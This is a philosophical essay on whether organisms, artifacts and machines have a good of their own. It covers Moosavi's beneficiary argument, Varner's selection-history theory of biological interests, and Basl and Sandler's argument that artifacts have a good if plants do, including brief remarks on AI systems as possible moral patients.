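The thing that has a goal need not be the thing that benefits when the goal is achieved. Eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits from seeing, not the eyes. An exercise routine has the purpose of making someone fitter, but it would be absurd to say that the routine is better off when she gets fitter. Basl defines an organism's good in terms of its ends and assumes that whatever has an end benefits from achieving it. Moosavi finds this assumption plausible for whole organisms but not for their parts.

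Her repair uses a particular theory of functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. Many philosophers try to explain the difference in purely causal terms. The philosopher Mark Bedau objects with the example of a stick that floats down a river, brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays where it is, but nobody would say that the stick is there in order to create the backwash. Bedau and Peter McLaughlin think that a purely causal account leaves out value, because an effect is a function only if it is good for someone or something.

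If so, people who say that a part has a function have already assumed that something can benefit from it. Moosavi builds her argument on this assumption. It has four premises:

1. Living organisms are goal-directed systems whose parts have functions.
2. Whenever we ascribe a function, we presuppose a beneficiary, which is an entity that has a good of its own and benefits when the function succeeds.
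3. At least some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the ends or interests of anything outside the organism.
4. The beneficiary of those functions cannot be outside the organism, so it must be the organism itself.

It follows that every living organism has a good of its own. In this argument, functions are evidence of interests rather than what creates them.

The argument also explains why having a function does not give hearts interests. A heart's pumping counts as a function because it serves the animal's ends, such as staying alive and developing. Apart from the animal, there would be no reason to count the pumping as a success and the thumping as a side effect. The heart's ends are therefore derivative, because they are ends only through their relation to the animal's ends. The heart receives some of the oxygen it sends round the body, but Moosavi treats whether this benefits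 the heart as a further question, and sees no reason to think it does merely because the heart has a function.

She gives the same account of cars. A car transports people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only transport is its function, obviously because people want transport. A driver who uses her car to intimidate cyclists doesn't make intimidation one of its functions. Functions still depend on human ends, but on something more widely shared than one driver's purposes, such as the designer's intentions or how people generally use cars.

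Moosavi calls this constitutive dependence, as opposed to causal dependence. A banknote, for example, depends causally on a printing press, which could vanish tomorrow without affecting the note's value. It depends constitutively on people's willingness to treat it as money, without which it would be only a piece of paper. She thinks a car depends on people in both ways. If an exact copy of a car came into existence by chance in a world without people, it could do the same things as the original, but it wouldn't be supposed to do any of them, so nothing it did would count as failing.

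This resolves the cases that were a problem for Taylor's distinction. The musician's parents caused her to have her goal, but it would still be a goal if they lost interest in music. Farmers have bred Merino sheep for long wool, so producing wool for textiles is a derivative end of the sheep. But the sheep's heart and legs have functions that do not depend on whether anyone wants wool. An animal can therefore have both derivative ends and ends of its own, and being bred for a purpose doesn't take away its own ends.

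The way people talk about functions gives this some support. Daniel Nicholson, a philosopher of biology, observes that people ascribe functions to whole artifacts and their parts, but to the parts of organisms and not to whole organisms. It makes sense to ask what a car or a root is for, but it is odd to ask what an oak is for unless someone planted it to give shade. Moosavi can explain this pattern because she thinks a thing has a function only if its working benefits something else.

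The fourth premise is open to doubt because some of an organism's functions seem to benefit other organisms. When a honeybee stings a mammal, its barbed sting usually stays in the skin and the bee dies. The sting presumably benefits the colony, if it benefits anything. However, the argument requires only that some of an organism's functions benefit the organism itself, as the bee's gut seems to.

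The argument depends most on its second premise. Moosavi admits that it succeeds only if the value-laden account of function does, and that many philosophers of biology reject that account because they think a scientific account of nature should not refer to what is good. She replies that we cannot simply assume this. If biologists' explanations rely on value, we have a reason to accept value as part of the natural world. She notes that even Larry Wright, whose work in the 1970s inspired the causal theories, now holds a view that includes value. But she does not try to settle the dispute. She claims that functions can support interests only if they involve value from the start, since a causal history doesn't show that anything is good for anyone. McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, likewise denies that the functions for which an organism's parts were naturally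 selected are a good guide to what benefits it.

Moosavi grants that there is something to the objection that her argument assumes its conclusion, but she answers that philosophers defend the value-laden account for reasons unrelated to the moral status of plants. On that account, each function has some beneficiary, but the other premises are needed to show that the beneficiary is the plant. So the argument is not circular. But a sentientist can accept the second premise and draw the opposite conclusion. If functions require a beneficiary, and only beings with experiences can benefit, then an oak's roots have no functions of this kind. They merely absorb water, which keeps the oak alive, and a botanist's research would be unaffected. The argument should therefore persuade someone who is more confident that roots have functions, in a sense that involves value, than that only sentient beings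 can benefit.

### A machine that serves its own upkeep

According to Taylor's argument, cars, knives and laptops have no interests because their functions depend on us now, not because of where they came from. This would be equally true of a car that had grown in a field. Not relying on origin is an advantage, because it avoids the objections about breeding and parental influence. But it also means that being manufactured doesn't rule out having interests, so the argument might allow interests to a machine whose functions did not depend on us.

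Suppose that engineers build a robot to mine copper in a desert. The robot also brushes dust from its solar panels and makes new bearings from scrap when the old ones wear out. The company goes bankrupt, everyone forgets about the robot, and the copper runs out, but the robot keeps brushing its panels. We would naturally say that the brush is for keeping the panels clean so that the robot can keep running. We can also say that a car's thermostat helps keep the car running, and add that the driver wants the car to run, but nobody wants the robot to run anymore.

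Moosavi could say that the brush lost its function when people stopped caring about the robot, which would match what she says about the car that appears by chance. But she would not say that sheep's hearts lose their functions when their farmer dies and they run wild, so she needs a reason to treat the robot differently. She says that removing humans does not change our conception of a lion or a tree as goal-directed. That is true, but it is a fact about how we already think of lions and trees, and most people have no settled conception of a machine that looks after itself.

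Alternatively, she could accept that the brush still has a function. By the second premise, something must then benefit from it. Nothing outside the robot plausibly does, so by the reasoning of the fourth premise, the robot itself must benefit. It would then have a good of its own, even though engineers designed every part of it to serve a mining company.

Her argument does not settle which of these answers is right. She says it cannot independently establish which entities have interests and is meant to clarify commitments we already have or might be willing to accept. This works well for oaks and cars, since most people agree that their parts have functions and that the car's functions are for us. It works less well for the robot, because whether the brush has a function depends on whether the robot can benefit, which is what we wanted to know.

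barnoldlaw's blog post *Moral Patients* (2023) reproduces a long extract from Moosavi's paper "Will Intelligent Machines Become Moral Patients?" (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2023). She argues that we have no reason to believe we will have to give moral protections to future AI systems. Following the philosopher Frances Kamm, she takes a moral patient to be something that counts morally in its own right and for its own sake. The *Mona Lisa* might count in its own right but not for its own sake, since preserving it is not good for the painting. She asks whether AI systems could meet both conditions, and describes her negative answer as common sense.

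The beneficiary argument alone would not justify such a general answer. It concerns only the interests that a thing has because of its functions, so it does not settle whether a machine with feelings has interests. It also excludes the forgotten robot only if we have already decided that the robot cannot benefit from its own upkeep. On this point, Taylor's reluctance to rule on self-regulating machines seems wiser than a flat denial.

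Anyone who still wants to exclude the robot but include the oak and the sheep needs a difference other than whom the parts serve. Varner proposes one that Taylor did not use: natural selection preserved the sheep's heart because hearts pump blood, whereas an engineer chose the robot's brush.

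## Varner's argument from natural selection

In chapter 3 of *In Nature's Interests?* (1998), Gary Varner begins by arguing that some of a human being's interests do not depend on what she wants. If a person can need something without wanting it, a plant might have needs of the same kind.

### Needs without desires

Varner's opponents define a person's interests by her desires. Most of them count what she would want if she knew enough and cared equally about every stage of her life. If they counted whatever she actually wants, antifreeze would be good for someone who mistook it for lemonade. They can also say that smoking can be bad for an ordinary smoker who wants to smoke, since she might stop if she cared as much about getting cancer at seventy as about enjoying a cigarette at twenty.

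Maude, whom Varner introduces by page 62, is a harder case. She wants to smoke and would still want to if she were well informed, yet Varner thinks smoking is bad for her in at least one respect, because it damages her lungs. If she decides that the pleasure is worth the damage, she is giving up one interest for another. She would be giving up nothing if her interests were only what she would want on reflection.

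Varner also considers sailors who got scurvy on long voyages. They needed vitamin C before anyone had heard of it. His opponents can reply that the sailors would have wanted it if they had known enough, but it is unclear how much they would have to know. A sailor who knew everything the physicians of his day knew would still not have wanted vitamin C. If he has to know everything that science will ever discover, it becomes hard to say what anyone's interests are before science is finished. That second difficulty doesn't refute the reply, since people can be ignorant of some of their interests and sure of others. But the example does suggest that the body's need for vitamin C explains why an informed sailor would want it, and not the reverse.

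When a cat wants to go out, it is hard even to imagine what its informed desire would be. Its owner keeps it in because of traffic and infectious disease, and she can sensibly wonder whether this is better for the cat. It doesn't help her much to ask what the cat would want if it understood viruses and could weigh next year against this afternoon. An animal that could do that would be so unlike her cat that she could learn little from its wishes. She can answer at least part of her question with facts about the cat's lungs and blood.

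### The psycho-biological theory

Varner keeps desires and adds biology. According to his psycho-biological theory, something is in an individual's interest if at least one of these is true:

1. The individual desires it.
2. The individual would desire it if sufficiently informed and impartial across the phases of its life.
3. It contributes to the biological function of some part of the individual.

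Maude's cigarettes satisfy the conditions about desire but work against the functions of her lungs. In *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, Holm (2012) points out that Varner gives no principle for settling such conflicts. An oak has no desires, so it can meet only the condition about biological functions.

That condition invites Feinberg's old comparison with the car, which needs petrol in order to work. Varner therefore sets himself three tasks:

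1. He must show that "plants have needs in some sense in which artifacts do not", as he puts it on page 62.
2. He must specify those needs in a way that isn't arbitrary.
3. He must show that those needs matter morally.

If the theory implied that can openers and cars have interests, Varner writes on the same page, "surely we should abandon the biological portion" of it.

### What a mule's eyes are for

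Varner defines a biological function on page 68. An effect is the biological function of a part of an organism if two conditions hold:

- (a) the effect is a consequence of the organism's having that part;
- (b) the organism has the part because the effect was adaptive for its ancestors.

A mule is the offspring of a donkey and a horse, and it is almost always sterile. It can see because it has eyes, so seeing meets condition (a). It has eyes because seeing helped generations of horses and donkeys survive and breed, so seeing also meets condition (b) and is therefore a function of the eyes. Flies drink at the corners of the mule's eyes, so feeding flies is also a consequence of having eyes. But it isn't a function of them, because the mule doesn't owe its eyes to any benefit its ancestors got from feeding flies. Anything that helps the eyes to see, such as treatment for an infection, is in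 the mule's interest.

The mule's sterility shows why it matters that the definition refers to the past. A mule's eyes will never help it leave descendants, so they would have no function if a part's function were whatever will improve its bearer's chances of reproducing. Yet a vet can tell when something is wrong with them.

Larry Wright supplied the model for such definitions in 1973. As McShane explains, Wright held that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. He meant this to cover both the second hand of a watch, which a watchmaker put there because it makes seconds easy to read, and the heart, which natural selection preserved because it pumps blood. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later developed accounts of biological function based on selection history. The survey *Teleological Explanation* describes Neander's "proper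 function" as the effect that led selection to favour a trait. Varner's condition (b) is narrower than Wright's "there because", since it mentions only what was adaptive for ancestors, and so it excludes the watch.

Varner says little about why he prefers a historical account, so Holm reconstructs the reasons. The main one is that biologists need to be able to say that a part is malfunctioning. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because that is why people have hearts. Accounts that mention only what a part does now have trouble with this:

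- Robert Cummins treats a function as a part's contribution to some capacity of a larger system. Neander objects that tectonic plates would then have the function of causing earthquakes.
- Christopher Boorse appeals to what parts normally contribute to survival and reproduction. If most people suddenly went blind, Neander replies, eyes would no longer have the function of seeing, whereas it seems clear that most eyes would be failing at it.
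- John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter identify a function with a part's tendency to improve its bearer's chances of surviving and reproducing. A failed heart has no such tendency, so it would have no function to fail at.

The historical account seems to complete Varner's first two tasks together. An oak's leaves carry out photosynthesis and also shade picnickers, but oaks have leaves because of the photosynthesis. The oak therefore needs sunlight. The evolutionary facts behind this need may be hard to discover, but they don't depend on anyone's preferences. A can opener has no such history, so it has no needs of this kind.

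Cummins later objected that selection doesn't explain why an organism has a part. Selection works on differences, and for millions of years all the mule's ancestors had eyes that could see, so selection favoured better sight. That might explain why the mule's eyes are good, but not why it has eyes. Varner can answer that selection also keeps parts from disappearing. Some fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes over many generations because poor sight does them no harm there. Horses and donkeys kept theirs because foals with bad eyes did worse.

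### When doing what ancestors did is bad for a plant

McShane imagines a plant to show that selected functions can differ from what is good for an organism. The plant evolved in a warm, moist climate, and its leaves have stomata, small pores whose structure lets a lot of water evaporate. Evaporation cools the leaves, and the wet soil replaces the lost water. Then the climate becomes cool and dry.

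Suppose that the leaves give off 0.9 litres of water a day. The roots could take up a litre a day in the old climate, but now they find only half a litre, so the plant soon wilts. Heavy evaporation still meets both of Varner's conditions. It results from the plant's pores, and the plant has those pores because heavy evaporation was adaptive for its ancestors. By Varner's definition, the plant therefore has an interest in anything that promotes heavy evaporation, such as a drying wind. A gardener who sprays the leaves with a film that partly blocks the pores saves the plant's life but acts against this interest. McShane assumes only that dying is bad for a living thing if anything is.

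Varner could point out that the film helps the roots, the leaf cells and the vessels that carry water, which have functions just as the pores do. The plant therefore has many interests in the film and one against it, much as Maude has interests on both sides. This reply correctly implies that the gardener should use the film. But it also implies that the rescued plant has lost something, and it is hard to see what, since a plant in a cool, dry place gains nothing from being able to shed a lot of water.

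John Basl gives a different reply in a later book that McShane discusses. A part can have several functions, each nested in a broader one. The pores let out a lot of water, which was once the right amount for the surroundings and so helped the plants survive and reproduce. All three descriptions of the pores' function are correct. If we choose one of the broader two, heavy evaporation is no longer what the pores are supposed to do in a dry climate. McShane answers that an account of welfare would have to give priority to the broadest function, survival and reproduction, and count the narrower ones only when they serve it.

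She adds that even this version leaves out new kinds of benefit. If a random mutation gave a plant a thicker coat of wax that saved it from drought, the wax would be good for the plant, although thick wax had never helped any of its ancestors hold in water. This objection works against someone who identifies an organism's interests with the selected effects of its parts, but Varner's wording avoids it. He requires only that a thing contribute to some biological function, even if the thing itself is new. Penicillin helps our lungs do what lungs have long done, although none of our ancestors took it, and the wax likewise helps the plant's roots and leaves perform their functions.

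Reproduction is more of a problem for Varner. McShane describes a plant that responds to drought by putting all its energy into seeds, so that it dies but leaves more offspring than it otherwise would. If selection favoured this response, the plant is functioning as it should. McShane thinks it is sacrificing its own welfare, so welfare can't be the same as reproductive success. Varner could resist, because it isn't obvious that a wheat plant would have a better life if it failed to set seed and lasted another month. But if he agrees with McShane and counts only survival as welfare, the plant's ancestry no longer seems to matter, because whether a film of wax will keep this plant alive depends on how the plant works and where it is growing now.

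Capraru proposes repairing the selection-history account by adding a condition that the part must contribute to a goal. This is meant partly to explain how a part can lose a function as a lineage evolves. Varner might use the condition to deal with the stomata, but he would have to alter it, because Capraru wants a single analysis that works equally well for functions that come from evolution and those that come from human intentions.

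### Selection among crystals and programs

Selection might also occur where nothing has interests. The stick that a river pins against a rock, described earlier, comes from Bedau's *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (1991). The stick meets Wright's definition, so it counts against any account on which such a causal loop is enough for a purpose. It doesn't count against Varner's account, however, because the stick has no ancestors for which the backwash was adaptive.

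In Bedau's other example, clay crystals do have something like ancestors. A crystal grows by adding layers that repeat the pattern of the layers beneath, including their flaws. When it breaks, the pieces can start new crystals with the same flaws. If some patterns spread faster than others, the crystals meet the basic conditions for natural selection, because they vary, pass on their variations, and leave more or fewer copies depending on those variations. Bedau imagines this happening in a world without life, where nothing has a function.

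Suppose a flaw makes crystals brittle. Brittle crystals break more often and so start more new ones, until most crystals in the stream bed have the flaw. Breaking is a consequence of the flaw, and today's crystals have the flaw because breaking caused earlier flawed crystals to multiply. If Varner's two conditions applied to crystals, breaking would be the flaw's function, and breaking a crystal would be good for it.

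Varner can reply that his definition concerns the parts of organisms, and a crystal isn't an organism. Nguyen considers the same repair in *A Functional Naturalism*: a thing has a function only if selection favoured its effect and it is part of something living. This excludes the crystals if they aren't alive, though Nguyen notes that Bedau himself later defended a very controversial view of life on which they are. But the oak and the crystal have both undergone natural selection, so the repair means that being alive, rather than natural selection, explains why only the oak has interests. Varner then needs a reason to require natural selection as well as life.

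Evolved computer programs, which are also artifacts of a sort, raise the same difficulty. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a short program that copied itself in a computer's memory. He had the system introduce occasional copying errors and remove old programs as the memory filled up, but he didn't score the programs on any task. Programs that copied themselves faster became more common. Before long, shorter programs appeared that had lost their own copying instructions and used those of their neighbours.

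These parasites use a few instructions to find a neighbour's copying code. Finding the code is a consequence of having those instructions, and a parasite has them because finding such code helped its ancestors to multiply. Both conditions seem to hold, so the program would have an interest in having neighbours to exploit. Few people will believe this, and I doubt Varner would.

Varner might object that Ray designed the whole environment, so this was not *natural* selection. But Ray didn't choose which programs survived or want any of them to become parasites. If arranging the conditions disqualified the result, bacteria that evolve resistance in a laboratory flask would have no interest in resisting the drug. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, mentions computer simulations alongside breeding as ways for a designer to create purposes by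 imitating natural selection. Varner's better reply is that the programs aren't alive, which is also the answer he needed for the crystals. Both are then excluded because they aren't alive, so having evolved, which is one thing people mean by "natural", is not enough to give something interests.

### From sailors to oaks, and why not to can openers

Varner still has to show that a plant's needs matter morally. He argues from the human examples, in which we give weight to needs that people know nothing about. A captain who secretly knew that limes prevent scurvy and threw them overboard would have wronged his crew, even if none of them had ever wanted a lime. If such needs matter in people, and plants have needs with the same biological basis, we can't dismiss the plants' needs merely because plants are unaware of them.

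A sentientist will say that the sailors' need mattered because scurvy is painful and because they wanted to live. The example of Maude is meant to block this answer, since she wants the cigarettes even after reflection. But she too will suffer if her lungs fail, and a sentientist can say that this suffering makes smoking bad for her. To separate the need from its effects on experience, Varner would have to consider someone like a permanently unconscious patient with a kidney infection. People disagree about whether curing the infection would do such a patient any good, and those who think it would are probably already inclined to say the same about the oak. The argument shows that a need can count even when the one who has it is unaware of it, but not that a need can count in something that is never aware of anything.

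Even if the argument succeeds, nothing in it favours natural selection over design. The human examples persuade us because damaged lungs and scurvy are bad for people, and we judge this without knowing how lungs evolved. Sailors with scurvy would have needed limes just as much if some tissue in their gums had arisen by accident and selection had never favoured it. A patient with a mechanical heart valve has to take drugs that stop clots from forming on it. She needs them as much as the sailors needed vitamin C, although the drugs protect a part that engineers designed. Varner can explain her need by pointing to her brain and kidneys, which did evolve and which depend on the valve. But her doctor is concerned with whether she will live and doesn't reason from how her organs arose.

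Moosavi's general version of the objection is that, even if Varner has found a real difference between the functions of organisms and those of artifacts, he never explains why only natural selection should give a thing a good of its own. Varner's definition separates oaks from can openers, but a definition that mentioned bark would do that too. To pass the relevant-difference test, a history of natural selection must be more than a scientifically respectable difference.

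Basl turns the objection into a rival theory. He agrees with Varner that interests depend on a history of selection but sees no reason why nature must do the selecting. A designer also keeps some arrangements and rejects others because of what they do. Basl admits that philosophers have not worked out selection by design very well. It need not involve inheritance or differences in reproduction, and neither the designer's intentions nor her actions are sufficient on their own. Still, it explains why a part is there, which is what Wright's definition requires. Completed this way, the theory gives interests to the can opener, a result that Varner said would be a reason to give up the biological part.

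McShane imagines a car designed with a button that makes it explode after a delay. The button's purpose is to blow up the car, but the explosion hardly seems to benefit the car. Defining the button's function by what leads manufacturers to copy it doesn't avoid the problem, because if such cars became popular, exploding would be the button's function by that standard too, and the car would be no better off. Varner could use this example to argue that design is the wrong kind of process to give a thing a good, because a designer can build something to be destroyed. However, natural selection can also produce things that destroy themselves, such as a plant that puts all its resources into its seeds and dies. If that plant still has interests, the possibility of self-destruction doesn't rule them out for the car.

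The first of Varner's two better replies is to claim only that a history of natural selection is one way to acquire interests, and perhaps not the only way. He already admits (p. 70) that his theory would deny interests to some possible living things, such as an organism without ancestors, so he regards his case for biocentrism as partial. The weaker claim would let him later attribute interests to those organisms on other grounds. But it would also leave open whether the can opener has interests, and he needed to rule that out.

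Or Varner could say that a part selected by an engineer serves the engineer's purposes, whereas natural selection has no purposes for a part to serve. His example of alien scientists counts against a simple version of this reply, because they can identify a missile's goal without knowing who built it. But he distinguishes a thing's goals from the functions of its parts. The aliens could see what the missile steers towards and still not know whether a small light on its casing is a signal or a decoration, because that depends on what the engineers intended, whereas the function of an oak's leaves doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

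If there is a relevant difference, it is this one, but it is Taylor's. It concerns whose purposes a part serves, and natural selection matters here only because it is usually why an organism's parts don't serve anyone else's purposes. Unless Varner can explain what selection itself contributes to a thing's good, he has not yet given someone who accepts his argument for the oak a reason to reject it for the can opener.

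## If plants have interests, do cars?

Varner held that any theory implying that can openers have interests must be wrong. Basl and Sandler were less sure. In one of their 2013 papers, they set out the argument that natural selection gives plants interests, restated it for artifacts, and looked for a premise that fails only for artifacts.

### Two parallel arguments

Their first argument concerns organisms that feel nothing:

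1. The parts and processes of non-sentient organisms have a history of selection, because they are there on account of what they did for the organisms' ancestors.
2. If an entity's parts and processes have a history of selection, the entity is goal-directed.
3. If an entity is goal-directed, it has a good of its own, and its goals determine what is good for it.
4. So non-sentient organisms have a good of their own.

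A flower makes nectar because nectar brought pollinators to its ancestors, so the nectar's purpose is to attract pollinators. The flower's other parts have purposes for the same reason, and together these purposes amount to surviving and reproducing. By the third premise, whatever helps the flower survive and reproduce is good for it.

The argument about artifacts changes only the first premise and the conclusion:

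1. People selected the parts and processes of almost all artifacts because these had effects that served people's ends.
2. If an entity's parts and processes have a history of selection, the entity is goal-directed.
3. If an entity is goal-directed, it has a good of its own, and its goals determine what is good for it.
4. So almost all artifacts have a good of their own.

A wheelbarrow has handles and a thermos has a lid because somebody wanted those parts to serve a purpose. Basl and Sandler write "almost all" to allow for things people make by accident.

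People clearly choose the parts of wheelbarrows. Anyone who wants to conclude that flowers have a good, without concluding the same about wheelbarrows, must therefore deny either that a history of selection makes a thing goal-directed or that being goal-directed is enough for having a good, and then find another argument that flowers have a good. The alternative is to accept that wheelbarrows have a good too.

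The two opening premises are less alike than they look, because the flower's nectar helped the flower's own ancestors, while the wheelbarrow's handles helped gardeners. Basl and Sandler treat this difference as unimportant, since the second premise requires only that some selection took place. A reader who agrees with Taylor's argument that machines get their purposes from people will think the premise should require more than that.

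The step from parts to wholes in the second premise is also rather quick. The premise seems to imply that a heart is goal-directed and has a good of its own, because a heart has parts with a history of selection. Basl later tightened the idea. In his 2019 book, as quoted by Moosavi, a non-sentient organism has something as an end only if there was selection for it at the level of individual organisms in the population from which the organism descends. This excludes the heart, but only because the rule is about organisms. There is no equally obvious rule for deciding whether the car, its engine or its carburettor is the thing with a good.

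### Rejecting the selection-history account

Boorse raised two well-known counterexamples to Wright's theory in 1976, and Basl and Sandler try to answer both. In the first, a scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine through a rubber hose. The hose breaks, and the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break releases gas and is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's definition its function would be to release gas. In the second, a man kicks a barking dog to hurt it and breaks its leg. The fracture causes pain and is there because the man wanted to cause pain, so its function would be to cause pain.

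Basl and Sandler answer the first case by separating the reason a thing exists from the reason it persists. The escaping gas explains why nobody has mended the hose but not why the hose broke. In their similar example about flowers, a new predator eats nectar and kills every flower that lacks it. The remaining flowers survive that season because they feed the predator, but they have nectar because it attracted pollinators, so attracting pollinators is still what the nectar is for. This is a good answer, and it shows that the theory can be stricter than Wright's version.

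The answer about the dog is weaker. A laptop that props open a door functions as a doorstop, but holding doors isn't its function. Basl and Sandler say that, similarly, one man's kick and intention need not give a fracture a function. This leaves open what does give an artifact its function, a gap Basl admits in his account of selection by design. The gap matters more for him and Sandler than for most people who write about functions, because they want to derive an artifact's good from its goals. If a family has used an old wheelbarrow as a flower tub for thirty years and a hole rusts through the bottom, we can't tell without the missing account whether the hole harms the wheelbarrow or benefits it by improving drainage.

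Basl and Sandler keep the selection-history account mainly because they see no rival to it. They accept that biologists use several notions of function and that no single analysis will fit them all. But they think the other notions only describe what a part does or contributes, and that only selection explains how a part can be *for* something in a world without a designer. They even accept an awkward result about exact duplicates with different origins, because without the account they could not explain why sunlight is good for a maple.

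Sentientists don't need to explain why plants would have interests and cars would not, since they think neither does. Biocentrists may doubt that selection is the only possible source of interests. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, objects to Basl and Sandler's reliance on selection and considers whether biocentrists could appeal instead to the way an organism's parts maintain it. If they could, the parallel between plants and cars would hold only for people who trace interests to selection.

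### Three candidate differences

Someone who accepts the selection-history account can still say that having a good takes more than being goal-directed, and that plants have some further feature that cars lack. Basl and Sandler apply the relevant-difference test to each proposed feature. Besides derivative purposes, discussed earlier in connection with Taylor, they consider being alive, being dynamic and having a natural origin.

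They take only a few lines to dismiss the obvious proposal that a thing must be alive to have interests. This requirement excludes soda cans and cell phones, but anyone who adds it without a reason is merely asserting that life matters, which is the point in dispute. If the reason is that living things have an internal organisation directed at goals, then artifacts have that too.

This is a fair demand for a reason, and Hunt made the same demand of Goodpaster. But it shows only that the word "alive" explains nothing by itself, and a biocentrist can reply by saying what living things do. So whether being alive matters to having interests depends on how well Basl and Sandler deal with particular things that living things do.

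Basl and Sandler reply that many machines are dynamic in much the same way as organisms, which respond to disturbances, repair themselves and metabolise. A computer doesn't metabolise, but it depends on electricity, speeds up its fan when the processor gets hot, and quarantines infected files. They add that organisms respond to damage and repair themselves only because doing so helped their ancestors. Without that advantage, there might have been organisms that did neither. Only metabolism would then separate those organisms from machines, and Basl and Sandler suspect that requiring metabolism is just another way of requiring life.

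Basl and Sandler compare how a computer and a plant react to a disturbance, but not how much of each is the result of its own activity. A computer's fan keeps the processor within a safe range of temperatures, but the computer made neither part and can't replace the fan when its bearing wears out. A maple grew the leaves whose pores close in dry weather, and it will grow new ones next spring. This difference might turn out to be irrelevant as well, but the fan example can't show that it is.

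The point about metabolism fails for another reason. A feature can be part of the definition of something and still explain why that thing matters. Feeling pain is part of being sentient, yet nobody accuses Singer of begging the question when he cites pain to explain why sentience matters. A biocentrist who cites metabolism isn't begging the question either, though she still has to explain why metabolism gives an organism a good of its own, and she may not be able to.

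Basl and Sandler have a stronger case on natural origin. Several environmental ethicists value wild things because they are independent of humans and continuous with evolutionary history. In 2008 Christopher Preston argued that such philosophers should oppose synthetic organisms, which break with descent with modification, the process by which every other organism came from earlier ones. Basl and Sandler ask whether a thing without that connection to evolutionary history might also lack a good of its own.

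They imagine a minimal organism, a cell with only the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. If someone withdraws its nutrients, it can no longer do these things. That seems to be enough to say that withdrawing them is bad for the cell, and it is hard to see how learning that engineers chose the genes could make this false. The argument won't persuade someone who thinks that nothing is bad for any bacterium. But for anyone who grants that starving an ordinary bacterium is bad for it, the argument that starving the engineered cell is bad for it too is close to decisive, since the two cells can be doing exactly the same thing as they starve.

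The minimal cell example doesn't support the claim that cars have interests, however. The cell feeds and repairs itself, so a biocentrist who thinks that being alive is what matters will accept that the cell has interests and still deny that the car does. The example is also awkward for Basl and Sandler. We judge that starvation is bad for the cell by looking at what the cell is doing now. If it doesn't matter whether nature or an engineer selected the cell's genes, one may wonder why it should matter that they were selected at all, yet Basl and Sandler's second premise is supposed to explain the cell's goals by that selection.

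### Could rust be bad for a pan?

Having found no relevant difference, Basl and Sandler accept that almost all artifacts have a good of their own. To make this easier to believe, they point out that people already say it's bad for a car to go without an oil change. Taylor would take this remark to be about the owner. But suppose human beings have died out, leaving their cast-iron pans to soak in water and their cars to rust. Basl and Sandler find it plausible that this would still be bad for the pans and the cars, even though no owners would be left to lose anything.

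The example shows that the remark isn't always about an owner, but not that it is about what benefits the pan. A rusty pan is a worse pan in the sense that it would be worse at frying, and we can say so even if nobody is left to fry an egg. In 1996, the philosopher Wayne Sumner distinguished perfectionist value, which is how good something is as a member of its kind, from prudential value, which is how well a life goes for the one living it. *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities* (Dussault 2018) explains the distinction through Sumner's example of a person who has developed her talents to a high level and is proud of it, but who wishes at the end of her life that she had spent more time just hanging out. She may be an excellent specimen of a human being and still have had a life that went less well for her than it might have.

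Sumner thinks that Attfield and Taylor's descriptions of a flourishing plant describe a good specimen, not a plant that is well off. Dussault extends the criticism to Varner, who explains what functions a plant's parts have but not how performing them matters to the plant's own welfare. If this is right, the third premise of both arguments is false, because having goals gives a thing standards by which it can do well or badly as a thing of its kind but doesn't by itself give it a good of its own.

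The criticism is serious for biocentrists because finding a difference between trees and tractors would not answer it. Even if the standards for a tractor come from farmers and those for an oak come from the oak itself, both might still be standards of excellence rather than welfare. Dussault points out that a rock's ability to fall is intrinsic to the rock, but nobody thinks that falling is therefore good for it. He concludes that philosophers have paid too much attention to the comparison with artifacts, which is only an indirect way of asking whether a plant's functions have anything to do with its welfare.

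Basl and Sandler suggest that their conclusion sounds absurd mainly because people assume they would have to take a car's good into account every time they drove. They leave open whether an artifact's good matters less morally than a plant's, or doesn't matter at all.

### Feinberg, Sapontzis and Kaufman on the same parallel

Other philosophers had noticed the likeness between plants and machines long before and had used it to argue against the view that plants have interests. Feinberg compared a tree to a car for this purpose, and Kaufman made a similar argument about machines. Dussault calls this kind of argument the *reductio ad artificium*, since it tries to refute the claim that plants have interests by deriving from it that artifacts have them too.

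Steve Sapontzis, whom Dussault quotes, based the argument on ordinary speech in *Morals, Reason, and Animals* (1987). A tractor needs oil, but we say oiling it is in the farmer's interest, not the tractor's. Sapontzis thinks the same is true of watering wheat that needs water. When a marsh needs protection from developers, he says the interests at stake are those of the migrating birds and other animals that live there, not the marsh's.

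Wheat is a convenient example for Sapontzis because the farmer and the wheat need the same thing. Weeds are a harder case for him because a gardener buys weed killer precisely because it is bad for weeds, and it would be odd to say that the damage to the weeds is really damage to her. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014), Basl uses this example against the view that a plant's good only reflects ours, though he grants that the way we talk is only a starting point. The example also doesn't separate plants from machines. A saboteur puts sand in an enemy truck's engine because sand is bad for the engine, and the damage isn't bad for the saboteur. We talk about weeds and trucks the same way in these cases, so ordinary speech helps biocentrists no more than it helps Sapontzis.

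In the 2014 paper, Basl states the parallel as the Comparable Welfare Thesis, which says that if non-sentient organisms have interests based on their goal-directed organisation, machines do too. He points out that someone can accept the thesis without accepting that either has interests. Feinberg, Sapontzis and Kaufman think that nothing can harm a machine, and conclude that nothing can harm a plant either. Basl and Sandler argue in the other direction, from the claim that plants have a good to the conclusion that machines have one too.

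Hardly anyone thinks that cars have interests we ought to respect. Even the standard that Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj propose for intelligent machines covers only those that are alive.

### Basl's case for ignoring machines

Basl's 2014 paper is about the machines of its day, such as chess computers, missile guidance systems and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. He distinguishes psychological interests, which require a capacity for attitudes such as liking or minding something, from what he calls teleo interests, which come from goal-directed organisation alone. A being that could see colours but had no reaction to them would be conscious but would have no psychological interests.

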